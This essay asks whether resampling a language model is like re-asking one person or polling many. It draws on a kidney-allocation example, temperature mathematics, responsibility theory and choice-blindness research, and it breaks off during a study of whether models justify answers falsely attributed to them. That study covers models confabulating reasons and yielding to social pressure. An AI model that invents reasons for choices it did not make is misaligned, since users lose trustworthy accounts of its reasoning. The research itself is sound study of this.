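# Is resampling a language model like asking one person again or like polling many people?

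## Asking a language model the same question again

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a piece of text continues. Companies turn these models into chat assistants, and a person who asks an assistant the same question twice may get two different answers. Often only the wording differs, but sometimes the second answer contradicts the first and gives an equally fluent reason. A resample is a new answer generated by the same model from the same input, without access to the earlier answer.

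Suppose a hospital has one kidney and two patients who need it. Patient A has waited longer, is a slightly better tissue match and needs the organ more urgently. Patient B is younger and would probably gain more years of life. An ethicist gives a model these facts and asks it to choose. She asks ten times, in the same words, each time in a new conversation. The model picks A seven times and B three times.

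If the ten answers came from people, their meaning would depend on how many people gave them. One doctor who chose A on seven days and B on three would seem undecided, and a relative of patient B could fairly ask why the choice changed from one day to the next. A seven-to-three split among ten doctors would seem normal, because the case is hard and doctors differ in how they weigh waiting time against years of life.

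Either picture could describe the model. On the one-respondent reading, the ethicist questioned a single agent ten times and it wavered. That may count against its reason-responsiveness, the capacity to recognise reasons and to let one's answers and actions change with them, because its answer varied across the ten conversations even though the reasons stayed the same. On the many-respondents reading, she heard from several personas. A persona is a recognisable character, with broadly coherent beliefs, values and traits, that a model can adopt. The ten answers would then come from a mixture, the distribution that results from drawing a persona at random and then drawing an answer from that persona. If 70 per cent of draws give a persona that always favours A, and the rest give one that always favours B, the ethicist should expect about the count she got. She should expect the same count if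 half the draws give a persona that picks A nine times in ten and the other half give one that picks A and B equally often.

If resampling a model is like asking one person again, the fair human comparison is within-person variation, which is how much one person's answers to the same question differ between occasions. If it is like polling many people, the fair comparison is between-person variation, which is how much different people's answers to that question differ. Psychologists report within-person variation as test-retest reliability, the agreement between answers on separate occasions, often as a correlation. The intraclass correlation is the share of total variance that lies between respondents rather than within them. If ten doctors each always repeat their own choice, the intraclass correlation is 1. If each doctor instead picks A at random with a probability of 0.7 every time,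 it is 0. Both groups could produce the same seven-to-three split if each doctor were asked only once.

Perhaps neither comparison fits. Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, argue that agents built on language models are not agents in the normal sense, partly because the underlying model stores no record of one interaction to use in the next. They write that if the same prompt leads to quite different outputs, it becomes doubtful whether there was an agent at all, beyond the random output of the model, whereas a doctor who gives different answers on two days is still the same doctor. Resampling also differs from polling many people, because ten doctors have had different educations and careers, while the model's ten answers come from one set of network weights. Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, counts the absence of stable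 respondent traits among the measurement problems peculiar to these models, and warns against treating dependent answers as independent observations. A thousand more resamples would give a very precise estimate of this model's leaning towards A, but no information about how other models or people choose.

The respondent could also be the virtual instance, meaning the model as it runs in one conversation, regardless of hardware. On this view, the ethicist asked ten respondents once each. Each answered only once, so none had a chance to waver. But unlike ten doctors, they did not differ in outlook before she asked.

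### How the model produces an answer

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes how a language model generates text, and the basic process has not changed since. The model works on tokens, which are words, parts of words, punctuation marks and the like. Given the tokens so far, w₁ to wₙ, the network computes a probability for each possible next token, written P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ). The software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats these steps on the longer text until the answer is complete.

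Suppose first that the ethicist wants only a letter. The network gives "A" a probability of 0.70 and "B" a probability of 0.30, and a random-number generator picks one. On Google's platform, the generator starts from a random seed unless the user fixes one, according to Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters*. The network would compute the same probabilities each time, apart from tiny numerical differences, so nothing in the model changed between an answer of A and an answer of B. Ten draws give only a very rough estimate of those probabilities, since a model that gave each letter 0.50 would still produce seven or more As in about 17 per cent of sets of ten draws.

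Longer answers involve more random draws. Shanahan and colleagues describe the possible continuations as a tree, where each candidate token opens a branch and a finished reply is one path from the root. An early draw can constrain everything after it. If the letter comes first, the network computes the explanation with that letter already in the text. If the explanation comes first, as it does in reasoning models, which write out working before they reply, an early draw of "waiting time" may tilt the rest of the text towards A.

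### Temperature

Before each draw the software can adjust the odds. The network's raw output is a score for each token, its logit, and temperature is a setting that flattens or sharpens the probabilities computed from those scores. With z for the logit and T for the temperature, the probability of token i is proportional to exp(zᵢ/T):

p(i) = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

The sum runs over all candidate tokens and makes the probabilities add up to 1. In the bare-letter version of the kidney question, let A have a logit of 0.847 and B a logit of 0. Three temperatures then give:

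| T | exp(z/T) for A | exp(z/T) for B | Probability of A | Expected As in ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.44 | 1 | 0.84 | 8.4 |
| 1 | 2.33 | 1 | 0.70 | 7.0 |
| 2 | 1.53 | 1 | 0.60 | 6.0 |

A leads in every row. Changing the temperature from 1 to T raises the odds of A against B to the power 1/T, which changes the size of A's lead but never reverses it. As T falls towards 0, the probability of A approaches 1, and as T grows, it approaches one half. If the two logits are equal, the two answers are equally likely at every temperature. A finding such as "the model gave the minority answer 30 per cent of the time" is therefore incomplete without the temperature. If that was at T = 1, the same model would give it about 16 per cent of the time at T = 0.5.

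This result holds for a single token. When the model reasons first, temperature acts on every token of the reasoning, and lowering it can make the less common verdict more common. Suppose the model can open with any of four considerations, and each one fixes the verdict. Years of life gained has a probability of 0.30 and leads to B. Waiting time (0.25), tissue match (0.25) and urgency (0.20) all lead to A. At T = 1 the model picks A 70 per cent of the time, as before. At T = 0.5 the share of A falls to about 65 per cent. As T approaches 0 the model always opens with the most probable consideration, years of life gained, and so always picks B. An ethicist who turned the temperature down to find out what the model "really" prefers would therefore get B, even though seven of her ten resamples had chosen A.

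She could not try this on many of the newest reasoning models. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* requires developers to remove temperature and top_p (a control that limits the draw to the most probable tokens) from their requests unless they set the reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol lack that setting, but GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna have it, so they still seem to allow a custom temperature for answers without reasoning. The entry for Astra's September release in OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) rules out custom temperatures and also log probabilities, which would have let a user find the 0.70 without counting answers. The restriction on temperature is older than Astra. In the thread *GPT-5 models* on OpenAI's forum, a developer quotes an error message from a GPT-5 model that accepts only the default value of 1.

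The other large providers are also removing developers' control over temperature. In its guide for developers moving to Claude Opus 5, Anthropic states that any non-default temperature has produced an error since Claude Opus 4.7, and recommends steering the model through prompts instead. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* likewise tells developers to omit the parameter. The software developer Schmalbach reports that Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite ignore the setting and that future generations will reject it. Ignoring the setting is worse for research than rejecting it, because a request for temperature 0 still returns a normal-looking answer and the experimenter may record a condition that never applied. People who run open-weight models on their own machines keep full control, but resamples from most of the leading commercial models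 now use whatever temperature the provider has chosen.

### Five ways of asking again

"Asking again" covers several procedures, which differ in what they hold fixed and in how much of the earlier answer reaches the model.

Many chat programs have a button that regenerates a reply. The software discards the last answer and draws another from the same point in the conversation. The model still receives everything before that point, including its own earlier replies, but not the discarded answer. Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A user asks a chat assistant to think of an object, asks it yes-or-no questions, gives up, and asks what the object was. The assistant names one that fits all its answers. If the user then regenerates the reply, it will sometimes name a different object that fits them equally well. A player who had settled on an object at the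 start could not do that. They add that the effect would disappear if the assistant wrote down its choice in a hidden monologue. A reasoning model's working can serve as such a monologue, but the choice stays fixed only if the software keeps that working when it regenerates the reply.

The ethicist used the second procedure, a new conversation with the same prompt. When the question is the first thing in the conversation, this is equivalent to regeneration, because the model receives the same input, samples a new answer, and has no access to its earlier one. The two procedures differ when the question comes late in a long exchange, because regeneration keeps the exchange and a new conversation drops it. Other things can also change between conversations. A chat program may insert the date or notes from earlier chats before the user's prompt, and the provider may have replaced the model. Lin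 asks researchers to record the model version, the settings and the date of each query, partly because providers sometimes update a model without notice.

Repeating the question at temperature 0, where a provider still allows it, is meant to remove chance. The formula has no value at T = 0, so the software takes the token with the highest score each time. The prompt is the same and no earlier answer reaches the model, so in principle all ten replies should match word for word, but in practice they may not. Anthropic notes that temperature 0 "never guaranteed identical outputs" on its earlier models. Google Cloud similarly warns that repeating a response with a fixed seed is only a "best effort". The usual explanation is that computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can alter the last digits of a sum, and that order may depend on how the server groups requests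 from different users. A difference that small will not overturn a lead of 0.70 to 0.30, but it can change which of two nearly tied words is chosen somewhere in the working, and the rest of the text then follows from a different word.

Ten matching replies at temperature 0 would also not show how strongly the model favors its answer. A model that gives the letter A a probability of 0.51 and one that gives it 0.99 both answer A every time.

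A paraphrase rewords the question without changing the relevant reasons. For example, "Who should receive the kidney?" might replace "Which patient should get the kidney?", with the same facts about both patients. The model and its settings stay fixed, and the input includes no earlier answers. But the network now computes its probabilities from different tokens, so the leaning may move from 0.70 to, say, 0.55 before any answer is drawn. Asking ten paraphrases once each therefore mixes variation from wording with variation from sampling, and a researcher who wants to separate them has to resample each wording several times. Psychological testing has long distinguished the two, and Lin applies the distinction to language models, using test-retest consistency for repeated administrations of the same test and parallel-forms equivalence for prompts with the same meaning.

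Last, the ethicist can ask again in the same conversation. The model is the same, but its input now includes her first question, the answer and the stated reason, so the second answer is not a resample. Perrier and Bennett stress that the model still has no memory, because the prompt only carries forward the text of earlier exchanges. How much is carried forward depends on the system. According to an Anthropic support article, developers who use Claude through its programming interface send back both the earlier messages and the encrypted record of the model's reasoning. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 by default makes the reasoning from all turns available to the model, whereas earlier models kept only the reasoning from the current turn. If a model were asked about the kidney a second time under the older default, its input would include its earlier verdict but not the reasoning that led to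 it.

If a model answers A twice in the same conversation, that is weak evidence of a settled view, because the first A is part of the text that the model continues. A switch to B is also hard to interpret. People often repeat a question because they doubt the answer, so the repetition may work as a hint that A was wrong.

Because the earlier answer is only text, a developer can also edit it, replacing A with B, and then ask the model for its reasons. Psychologists do something similar when they study choice blindness, in which people fail to notice that their choice has been swapped and often give reasons for the option they did not choose. According to Anthropic, such an edit produces an error on Claude Fable 5.2 if the developer sends back reasoning that followed the altered passage. The developer can have the affected reasoning dropped so that the request goes through.

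### Asking a person again

None of these procedures is equivalent to interviewing the same doctor twice. A doctor who chose patient A in March may remember that answer in June and repeat it to be consistent. She may also have thought about the case since then, discussed it with colleagues or lost a patient who resembled B. Memory tends to make her answers agree, while experience and reflection can change her mind, sometimes for good reasons. A new conversation with a model removes all of these influences. A researcher could do the same with the doctor only by returning her to the exact state she was in before the first question.

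The measured variation in one person's answers therefore includes both chance wavering and real changes of mind, and the doctor's memory may hide some of both. The ethicist's ten resamples vary without any change of mind, because none of the conversations followed from another. If the doctor changes her answer in June, the researcher can ask her why, and she may be able to name something that happened in April.

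## When variation counts against responsiveness to reasons

The seven-to-three split in the kidney case counts against the model only if it shows that the model failed to respond to the facts about the two patients. Philosophers have studied such failures in people, mostly to decide when someone is morally responsible for an action. In their book chapter *Moral Responsibility for Actions* (1998, online 2012), Fischer and Ravizza start from the idea that a person controls an action if it comes from the person's own mechanism (the way the choice came about) and that mechanism responds at least weakly to reasons.

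### Receptivity and reactivity

Fischer (2010), in *Precis of My Way*, distinguishes receptivity, the ability to recognise the reasons that exist, from reactivity, the ability to choose according to them. A doctor deciding whether patient A or patient B gets a kidney fails in receptivity if she never notices that A is the better tissue match. If she sees that A has the stronger claim but gives the kidney to B because B's family has been shouting at her, she fails in reactivity.

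Fischer tests for these abilities by holding fixed the kind of mechanism that produced the choice and considering other situations in which the agent has good reason to choose differently. The agent need not have been able to choose differently in the actual situation. Fischer imagines steering a car to the right when, unknown to him, a fault would have sent it right whatever he did. He still guides the car, because the steering works normally on this occasion. Likewise, a model at temperature 0 that could only have answered A may still have answered A because of the facts.

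The next issue is how responsive the mechanism has to be. If responsibility required an agent to act on every sufficient reason, weak-willed people would not be responsible for their lapses. Requiring the agent to act on a reason in just one possible situation would be too weak. *Reasons-Responsiveness and Moral Responsibility* illustrates this with a shoplifter who meets the weaker requirement but does not, intuitively, become responsible by meeting it. Fischer and Ravizza call this the problem of strange patterns. A model would have the same defect if it gave the kidney to A whatever the facts, except when B's surname was Quill. Their solution requires the agent to recognise reasons in an intelligible pattern (receptivity), but to act on them in only at least one possible situation (reactivity).

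The low bar for reactivity is controversial. The philosopher Alfred Mele objected with the case of Fred, whose agoraphobia has kept him at home for ten years. Fred misses his daughter's wedding, though he would have left if the house had been on fire. In *Replies*, Fischer and Ravizza (2000) maintain that Fred is responsible for staying in, because a mechanism that can react to one reason can react to others, but they would not blame him. They also suggest that an agent's whole profile of receptivity and reactivity could help determine how much praise or blame it deserves. For language models, the profile is more useful than a yes-or-no verdict. The ethicist could raise the years patient B would gain from two to five, ten and twenty, resample at each step, and see where the answers begin to shift and how steeply.

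### The same mechanism across resamples

Fischer gives no rule for when two choices come from the same mechanism. He relies on intuitions about clear cases, such as the contrast between ordinary practical reasoning and electronic stimulation of the brain. The ethicist's ten conversations look like a clear case of the same mechanism, since the weights, prompt and settings were identical and only the random numbers differed.

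Fischer treats a person's practical reasoning as a single mechanism even though it takes up different considerations on different occasions, and by that standard the model's whole procedure for producing an answer is a single mechanism too. A defender of the model could divide this procedure more finely, so that a reply that reasons from waiting time comes from one mechanism and a reply that reasons from years of life comes from another. Each might respond well to the facts it deals with, and then a switch from A to B would not count against either. But this excuses variation too easily, because a doctor who chose B on three days out of ten could likewise claim that she had used a different mechanism on those days. The finer division becomes more plausible if the replies come from different personas, each with its own settled way of weighing the facts.

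### Balanced, one-sided and changed reasons

With the mechanism fixed in this way, the reasons determine what a varying answer shows. If the two patients have equally strong claims, neither answer is a mistake and variation does not count against the model. A hospital might even prefer variation, because a lottery treats equal claims fairly. A model that always chose the patient listed first would be more consistent but no more responsive to reasons.

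Many other cases are hard because one patient has the better claim but it is difficult to tell which. Suppose the facts make it 70 per cent likely that A has the better claim. A model that always answers A will be right 70 per cent of the time, while one that answers A in 70 per cent of resamples will be right only 58 per cent of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Varying the answer to match one's uncertainty therefore lowers accuracy. This is a mild criticism, because the model may have recognised every reason there was.

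Now suppose that B's body would almost certainly reject the organ. Choosing B is then a mistake. If a model chooses B in one resample out of ten, it has failed in that resample either to recognise a decisive reason or to act on it, and the counts don't show which. But the other nine answers are some evidence that the model can do both and sometimes doesn't. The lapses count against its reliability, and they count more when they are more frequent or the facts are more one-sided.

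The most serious of these failures is an answer that stays the same when the reasons change. If the ethicist swaps the two patients' circumstances and the model still answers A ten times out of ten, she has found no sign that the circumstances affect its answer. This is evidence that the model lacks the ability to respond to reasons, whereas occasional lapses are compatible with having it. The change has to be large enough to reverse the correct verdict, because a model that answers A both when A's claim is slightly stronger and when it is much stronger has done nothing wrong. A single pair of cases is also limited evidence, because the model, like Fred, might respond to a stronger reason that the ethicist did not try.

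### A model that varies and a model that never does

Variance can be a badly misleading measure of responsiveness, as two imaginary models show. The ethicist writes two versions of the kidney case. The first favours A, and the second swaps the patients' circumstances so that it favours B. Model X answers A 70 per cent of the time on the first version and 20 per cent on the second. Model Y answers A every time on both.

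X varies and Y does not, but only X's answers carry information about the facts. Mutual information measures how much, in bits, where 1 bit is enough to settle a choice between two equally likely possibilities. The calculation uses the entropy H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), which is the uncertainty about an answer that is A with probability p. If the ethicist uses the two versions equally often, X answers A 45 per cent of the time overall. Its mutual information is the uncertainty about its answer when one does not know the version, minus the average uncertainty when one does:

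I = H(0.45) − ½[H(0.70) + H(0.20)] = 0.993 − ½(0.881 + 0.722) ≈ 0.19 bits

For Y, there is no uncertainty in either case, so the result is 0. Two more imaginary respondents, a fair coin and a model that always gives the opposite of X's answer, help show what the different measures detect.

| Respondent | Share of A when the facts favour A | Share of A when the facts favour B | Chance that two resamples agree | Mutual information (bits) | Answers that fit the facts |
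|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.63 | 0.19 | 75% |
| Y | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 50% |
| Fair coin | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 50% |
| X reversed | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.19 | 25% |

A researcher who looked only at agreement between resamples would rank Y first, although Y's answers fit the facts no more often than the coin's. Mutual information corrects that mistake, but it gives X and the reverse of X the same score. The researcher also needs the last column, because a respondent that consistently favours the weaker claim is sensitive to the facts in the wrong direction.

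If X responded only to the patients' circumstances, swapping them should have lowered its share of A answers from 70 per cent to 30 per cent. The share fell to 20 per cent, so something else must also have affected its answers, perhaps a slight bias towards the letter B or towards the patient listed second.

X's lapses are also easier to repair than Y's insensitivity. If the ethicist takes the majority verdict of eleven resamples, X picks the patient with the stronger claim about 92 per cent of the time when that is A and about 99 per cent when it is B, while Y still always picks A. Strictly speaking, X's majority vote is a different and more responsive mechanism than a single reply from X, even though both use the same network.

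The test also works on single answers. Suppose the software draws a random number between 0 and 1, and X answers A if the number is below its probability of A. If we keep the number fixed and exchange the facts, X answers A on both versions when the number is below 0.2, and B on both when it is above 0.7. In between, which is half of all draws, X gives the answer the facts favour on each version. In those draws its answer depends on the facts in a strict sense, because the same mechanism with the same random number would have produced the opposite answer if the facts had been reversed. No other way of turning random numbers into answers could lower that share below half. Some could raise it, to 90 per cent at most, though X would then pick the weaker claim on both versions in some of those draws.

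### Replaying a choice

Resampling resembles a thought experiment from the debate about free will. Libertarians hold that people have free will and that it is incompatible with determinism, so a free choice must be one that the past and the laws of nature leave open. In 2000 Peter van Inwagen published an argument that this openness would not help make the choice free. Buchak's *Free Acts and Chance* explains the argument with Alice, who is deciding whether to lie. After she lies, God repeatedly returns the universe to its state just before the choice and lets events run again. In this example, Alice has lied 35 times after 100 replays, 326 times after 1,000 and 3,076 times after 10,000.

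The argument has three premises. First, if Alice's choice is undetermined, the proportion of lies will almost certainly converge on some number, here about 0.3. Second, if the proportion converges on 0.3, Alice had an objective probability of 0.3 of lying on the original occasion. Third, an act with a definite objective probability beforehand is a matter of chance, like the result of tossing a biased coin, so it cannot be free.

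Resampling gives the model the same input and leaves its weights unchanged, so it is much closer to what God does for Alice than asking a person again can be. But because God restores the whole universe, any variation in Alice's choice must come from an undetermined event. In the kidney case, the variation comes from the random numbers, which are the only thing a new conversation doesn't restore, and they are generated without any information about either patient.

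Buchak's own reply to van Inwagen does not apply to a language model. She points out that the law of large numbers guarantees convergence only if each replay has the same definite probability, which is what the argument was supposed to establish. Alice might lie once, then tell the truth 9 times, lie 90 times, tell the truth 900 times, and so on, so that the proportion of truths would swing between about 1/11 and 10/11 forever. Buchak concludes that free acts may lack objective probabilities. With a language model, however, the software computes the 0.70 and draws from it afresh each time, so the first two premises are practically true by construction, at least if the output of a number generator counts as chance.

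Several of van Inwagen's critics reject the remaining premise, that chance excludes control. Pruss (2022) considers three possible results of the replays: the proportion settles strictly between 0 and 1, every choice is the same, or the proportion never settles. He argues that the first result is no evidence against the agent's control. One reason is that the other two would not be better evidence of control. Identical choices would suggest that the agent could not have chosen otherwise, and a proportion that never settled would hardly suggest more control than a stable one.

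Shabo develops the worry about luck differently in *Why Free Will Remains a Mystery*, arguing that libertarians cannot plausibly distinguish the undetermined actions they call free from openly randomised outcomes, which nobody would call free. A language model's answers are openly randomised, so a libertarian would have especially weak grounds for treating their variation as a sign of free will.

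Shabo's argument is aimed at libertarians, and Fischer is not one. He does not want responsibility to depend on whether the laws of nature carry probabilities of 100 or 99 per cent, and his account allows for either. He also doubts that an arbitrary alternative can give an agent control it would otherwise lack. On his view, a 30 per cent chance of B does not make the model's answer of A freer, and chance alone does not disqualify the answer either. However, Fischer's examples involve chances of 99 or 99.9 per cent. A mechanism that departs from its usual verdict in three cases out of ten does so far more often, and his account does not include a threshold at which randomness starts to matter.

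The worry about luck is strongest for single answers. The facts and the network explain why B had a probability of 0.30, but only the random number explains why the model answered B rather than A in this conversation. If the two patients' claims are equal, A's relatives have little to complain about, because something had to break the tie. But if A's claim is clearly stronger, they can object that A lost because of a random number. The model still generally tends to follow the facts, but it failed to do so in A's case.

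### Keshet's argument that sampling is not choosing

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, a paper for a machine-learning conference, argues that language models are not proper subjects of moral responsibility. The argument has five steps:

1. Moral responsibility requires commitment-bearing agency, in which the agent stands behind its actions and can answer for them.
2. Such agency requires intrinsic intentionality and the capacity to regard one's actions as one's own.
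3. Such agency is the kind of free will that matters for responsibility.
4. Systems built on the transformer, the network design behind most language models, lack intrinsic intentionality and the capacity for self-attributed action.
5. They are therefore not proper subjects of moral responsibility.

Intentionality is the property of being about something. A state has it intrinsically if the state means something to whoever is in it. A person who thinks "there is a dog in the yard" means something by it, and is mistaken if there is no dog. A thermometer's reading of 22 °C is about the temperature only because people interpret it that way, and if the reading is wrong, the thermometer is faulty rather than mistaken. According to Keshet, language models are like the thermometer in both respects.

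At the fourth step, Keshet argues that "randomness introduces indeterminacy, not authorship", so a model that gives different answers when sampled repeatedly has not been shown to choose between them. That seems right, but it settles less than the title suggests. Keshet also holds that free will depends on acting for reasons and owning one's actions, not on indeterminism as such. A model that gave the same answer every time would fail the fourth step just as badly. The argument is therefore a reason not to treat varying answers as evidence of free choice, but it gives no reason to treat them as evidence that the model is unresponsive to reasons.

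The case for the fourth step rests largely on how the models work. Keshet describes training as next-token prediction on human text, with no sampling until the model is in use. This is true of the first stage of training, but companies then train reasoning models by reinforcement learning, in which the model samples its own answers and the ones that score well become more likely. None of this proves that a model's words mean anything to it, but a description of the first stage alone can't rule that out.

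A compatibilist holds that free will can exist in a deterministic world as long as actions have the right kind of causes, usually ones that respond to reasons. Keshet accepts that standard for the sake of argument and replies that models fail it too, because statistical correlations, not reasons, govern their behaviour. The contrast between correlations and reasons is doubtful, because a neuroscientist could describe a doctor's deliberation entirely as nerve cells firing, and it would not follow that the doctor ignored the patients' claims. Fischer's test concerns what a mechanism does when the reasons change, and model X meets at least part of it. Experiments can show whether a real model does. Keshet still has a reply, because Fischer requires an agent to recognise reasons as reasons, some of them as moral reasons, and a shift in the count of As and Bs is weak evidence of that.

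Functionalists define a mental state by its causal role, whatever material plays that role. Keshet replies that a system can match a person's inputs and outputs without its states meaning anything to it. Many functionalists would agree, because they care about the organisation between input and output. The remaining dispute is whether a system with the right organisation could still lack intrinsic meaning. Keshet offers no test for that beyond the general arguments about symbols and meaning. Resampling cannot help either side much, because it only produces more outputs.

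In one of Keshet's examples, a model asserts in one context that people ought to keep their promises and later justifies breaking them in another, but cannot reconcile the two. But the reasons may differ between contexts, and a person who keeps most promises but breaks one to save a life is not being inconsistent. If the contexts differ in no relevant way, the ethicist could put both answers into a single conversation and ask the model to reconcile them. She would learn about the model's behavior in that conversation, though perhaps not in the two earlier ones.

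Fischer's view of ownership is closer to Keshet's than one might expect from a compatibilist. A person under secret hypnosis might respond to reasons perfectly well without being responsible, so Fischer adds the condition that the mechanism must be the agent's own. It becomes the agent's own when the agent takes responsibility for acting from it. Taking responsibility involves real beliefs about oneself and is more than "a matter of saying certain things". A language model that writes "I take responsibility for this recommendation" has not obviously met that condition. Keshet may therefore be right that models are not morally responsible, even if some of them respond to reasons.

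### Statelessness and the conditions of agency

Perrier and Bennett doubt that varying outputs come from an agent, and they base this doubt on one of four conditions that any agent has to meet. An observer has to be able to distinguish the agent from its environment (identifiability), follow it through a session (continuity), find the same agent again in another session (persistence) and describe it without contradiction (consistency). They argue that agents built on language models have trouble meeting these conditions because the models sample randomly, are sensitive to wording and keep no memory between interactions (statelessness).

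They add that theories of agency typically presuppose consistency under identical conditions. No retest can check this in people, because it can't recreate identical conditions. Libertarians about free will reject the requirement, because they think a free agent could have chosen differently with everything else the same. A language model that answers differently when resampled therefore fails a requirement that is not part of every theory of agency and that people have never been tested on.

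Perrier and Bennett consider the objection that people and companies also vary and are still agents. They reply that a person persists however others describe her and a company persists through stable legal practice, whereas an agent built on a language model depends on the text that sets it up. This difference is real, but it concerns whether the same agent is present, not whether that agent responds to reasons. Model Y, for example, would look like a very stable agent even though it ignores every fact in the case.

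Perrier and Bennett's later paper, *Agent Identity Evals* (2025), makes the distinction measurable by defining an identifiability score. The experimenter starts an agent many times from the same prompt, possibly with different random seeds, and asks it each time for its name or role. The score is the largest share of replies that match a single expected description. If the prompt had set up the kidney model as a transplant adviser, and it called itself one in all ten conversations, it would score 1, even though its verdicts split seven to three. A model could also describe itself differently every time and still always choose A, so neither kind of consistency can be inferred from the other.

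A functionalist might answer that such questions of identity do not matter as long as the system does its job. Perrier and Bennett accept that the problems may have little effect in some uses, and say their extent is largely an empirical question, but they expect serious consequences for complex, high-stakes planning. Their concern is reasonable for an agent that has to carry out a plan over many sessions, but it applies less to the ethicist's question, which the model can answer within one conversation.

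Statelessness matters more for ownership than for responsiveness. We judge whether a mechanism responds to reasons by comparing what it does in different possible situations, and for a question like the kidney case it needs no memory of earlier answers. But Fischer and Ravizza hold that moral responsibility is historical, because it requires an earlier process in which the agent took responsibility. A new conversation has no history of its own. The network has its training, but all its conversations share that history, and it is unclear whether anything in it amounts to taking responsibility.

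### If the answers come from several agents

So far we have assumed that all ten answers came from one respondent. If they came from several, the split need not count against any of them, since each could have good reasons and stick to them. To say that someone wavered, the ethicist would have to show that one agent would give both answers when presented with the same facts.

The figures for model X can then mean very different things. Suppose X is a mixture of personas. In 20 per cent of conversations it adopts one that always answers A, in 30 per cent one that always answers B, and in the remaining half one that always picks the patient with the stronger claim. The share of A answers is 20 + 50 = 70 per cent when the facts favour A and 20 per cent when they favour B. These are X's figures, although each persona always gives the same answer to the same facts. In half of the conversations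 the persona responds perfectly to the facts, with 1 bit of mutual information, and in the other half it does not respond to them at all. The average for a single conversation is 0.5 bits, well above the 0.19 bits calculated from the pooled answers.

The pooled figure can also exceed what any single agent achieves. Suppose that each persona always gives the same answer regardless of the facts, but the facts influence which persona the model adopts. The model adopts a persona committed to A in 70 per cent of conversations with the version that favours A, and in 20 per cent with the version that favours B. The answers then carry 0.19 bits of information about the facts, even though no persona responds to reasons, because the process that selects the persona is sensitive to the facts.

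## Different reasons on different samples

Each of the ethicist's ten replies gives a reason as well as a verdict. Among the seven that chose patient A, three might cite A's longer wait, two the tissue match and two the urgency of A's condition. If these reasons led to the verdicts, the model is even less settled than the seven-to-three split suggests. But an explanation can be fluent and sincere without describing what produced the choice. Psychologists have shown this in people by asking them to explain choices they did not make.

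### Explaining a choice one did not make

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face they found more attractive. Each person judged 15 pairs. After some of the choices, the experimenter slid the chosen photograph across the table and asked why they had chosen it. In three trials, the experimenter used a card trick to give the participant the rejected photograph instead.

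Participants noticed the swap at the time in 46 of 354 swapped trials, or 13 per cent. The researchers then interviewed everyone with increasingly direct questions, explained the trick, and let anyone who claimed to have noticed it pick out the swapped photographs. Even with doubtful cases included, the total was no more than 26 per cent. People noticed more often when they could look for as long as they liked, but the similarity of the two faces made no difference. Before revealing the trick, the researchers asked those who had noticed nothing whether they would spot such a swap, and 84 per cent believed they would. Johansson told the British Psychological Society that the interviews also ruled out that people had noticed but were afraid to say so.

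Raters who did not know which choices were real found no difference in emotion, detail or certainty between the reasons for real choices and the reasons for swapped ones. Many of the reasons for swapped choices would have suited either face. Some must have been invented on the spot, as when a person who had picked a blonde woman but was shown a dark-haired one cited her dark hair. Others must have come from the original choice, as when someone shown a solemn woman praised her smile.

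Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about telling more than we can know*, looked for subtler differences between people's reasons for real choices and their reasons for swapped ones. They collected new reasons from 80 people, who detected 27.5 per cent of the swaps, and counted features such as hesitations, laughter, hedges, nouns and adjectives. Only two of nearly fifty comparisons were significant at the 5 per cent level, about as many as chance alone would produce. When the experimenter encouraged people to talk for up to a minute, their reasons for real choices contained slightly more nouns and more positive adjectives.

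The researchers suggest that people may also invent many of their ordinary reasons. The lack of a difference is only weak evidence for this, because true and invented reports can use the same sort of words. But it does show that a listener cannot tell them apart by how they sound.

The kidney question is a moral one, while attractiveness is a matter of taste, and people may care little which stranger's face they chose. *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (Hall, Johansson and Strandberg, 2012) found a similar effect for moral opinions. A trick paper questionnaire reversed two of the answers participants had just given. Sixty-nine per cent of participants missed at least one reversal, and many argued coherently for the opposite of their original position. The dissertation *Choice Blindness* (2006) extends the effect to taste and smell, where people detected no more than a third of the swaps.

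People can also make the opposite mistake. *The right face at the wrong place* (Vogel, Hall and colleagues, 2024) reports that people confidently rejected the outcome they had wanted if they had reached it through an incorrect action. Apparently people judge whether an outcome was their choice partly from what they did, not only from remembering what they preferred.

### Swapped preferences in people and models

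Companies train chat assistants partly on human judgements about which of two answers is better. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested whether people making these judgements would notice a swap, then ran a related test on language models.

In the human part, 50 crdworkers recruited online each compared 20 pairs of answers written by an AI system. Four times, the page that asked for a justification displayed the rejected answer under a heading that described it as the participant's selection. Participants pointed out only 18 of the 200 swaps. Wu then had language models sort the justifications by the answer they fitted, and checked the results by hand:

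| What the justification did | Share of 200 |
|---|---|
| Pointed out the swap | 9.0% |
| Fitted the displayed answer | 21.0% |
| Fitted the answer originally chosen | 34.5% |
| Was too vague to fit either in particular | 35.5% |

One participant chose an answer that linked the name "morning star" to the planet Venus. The page then displayed an answer that called Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised it as "specific and accurate". Clear inventions like this made up only about a fifth of the justifications, while over a third still reflected the original choice, even though the participant had not objected to the swap. A person can therefore miss the swap and still give a reason for the original choice.

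In the model part, Wu gave fifteen models from eight providers 200 pairs of answers at temperature 0. Each model chose an answer and explained why. The experimenter then replied in one of three ways. In the misattribution condition, the experimenter calmly thanked the model for preferring the answer it had rejected and asked it to elaborate. In the social-pressure condition, the experimenter acknowledged the model's real choice but called the other answer much better and urged the model to reconsider. In the control condition, the experimenter used the same calm wording as in the misattribution condition but named the model's real choice.

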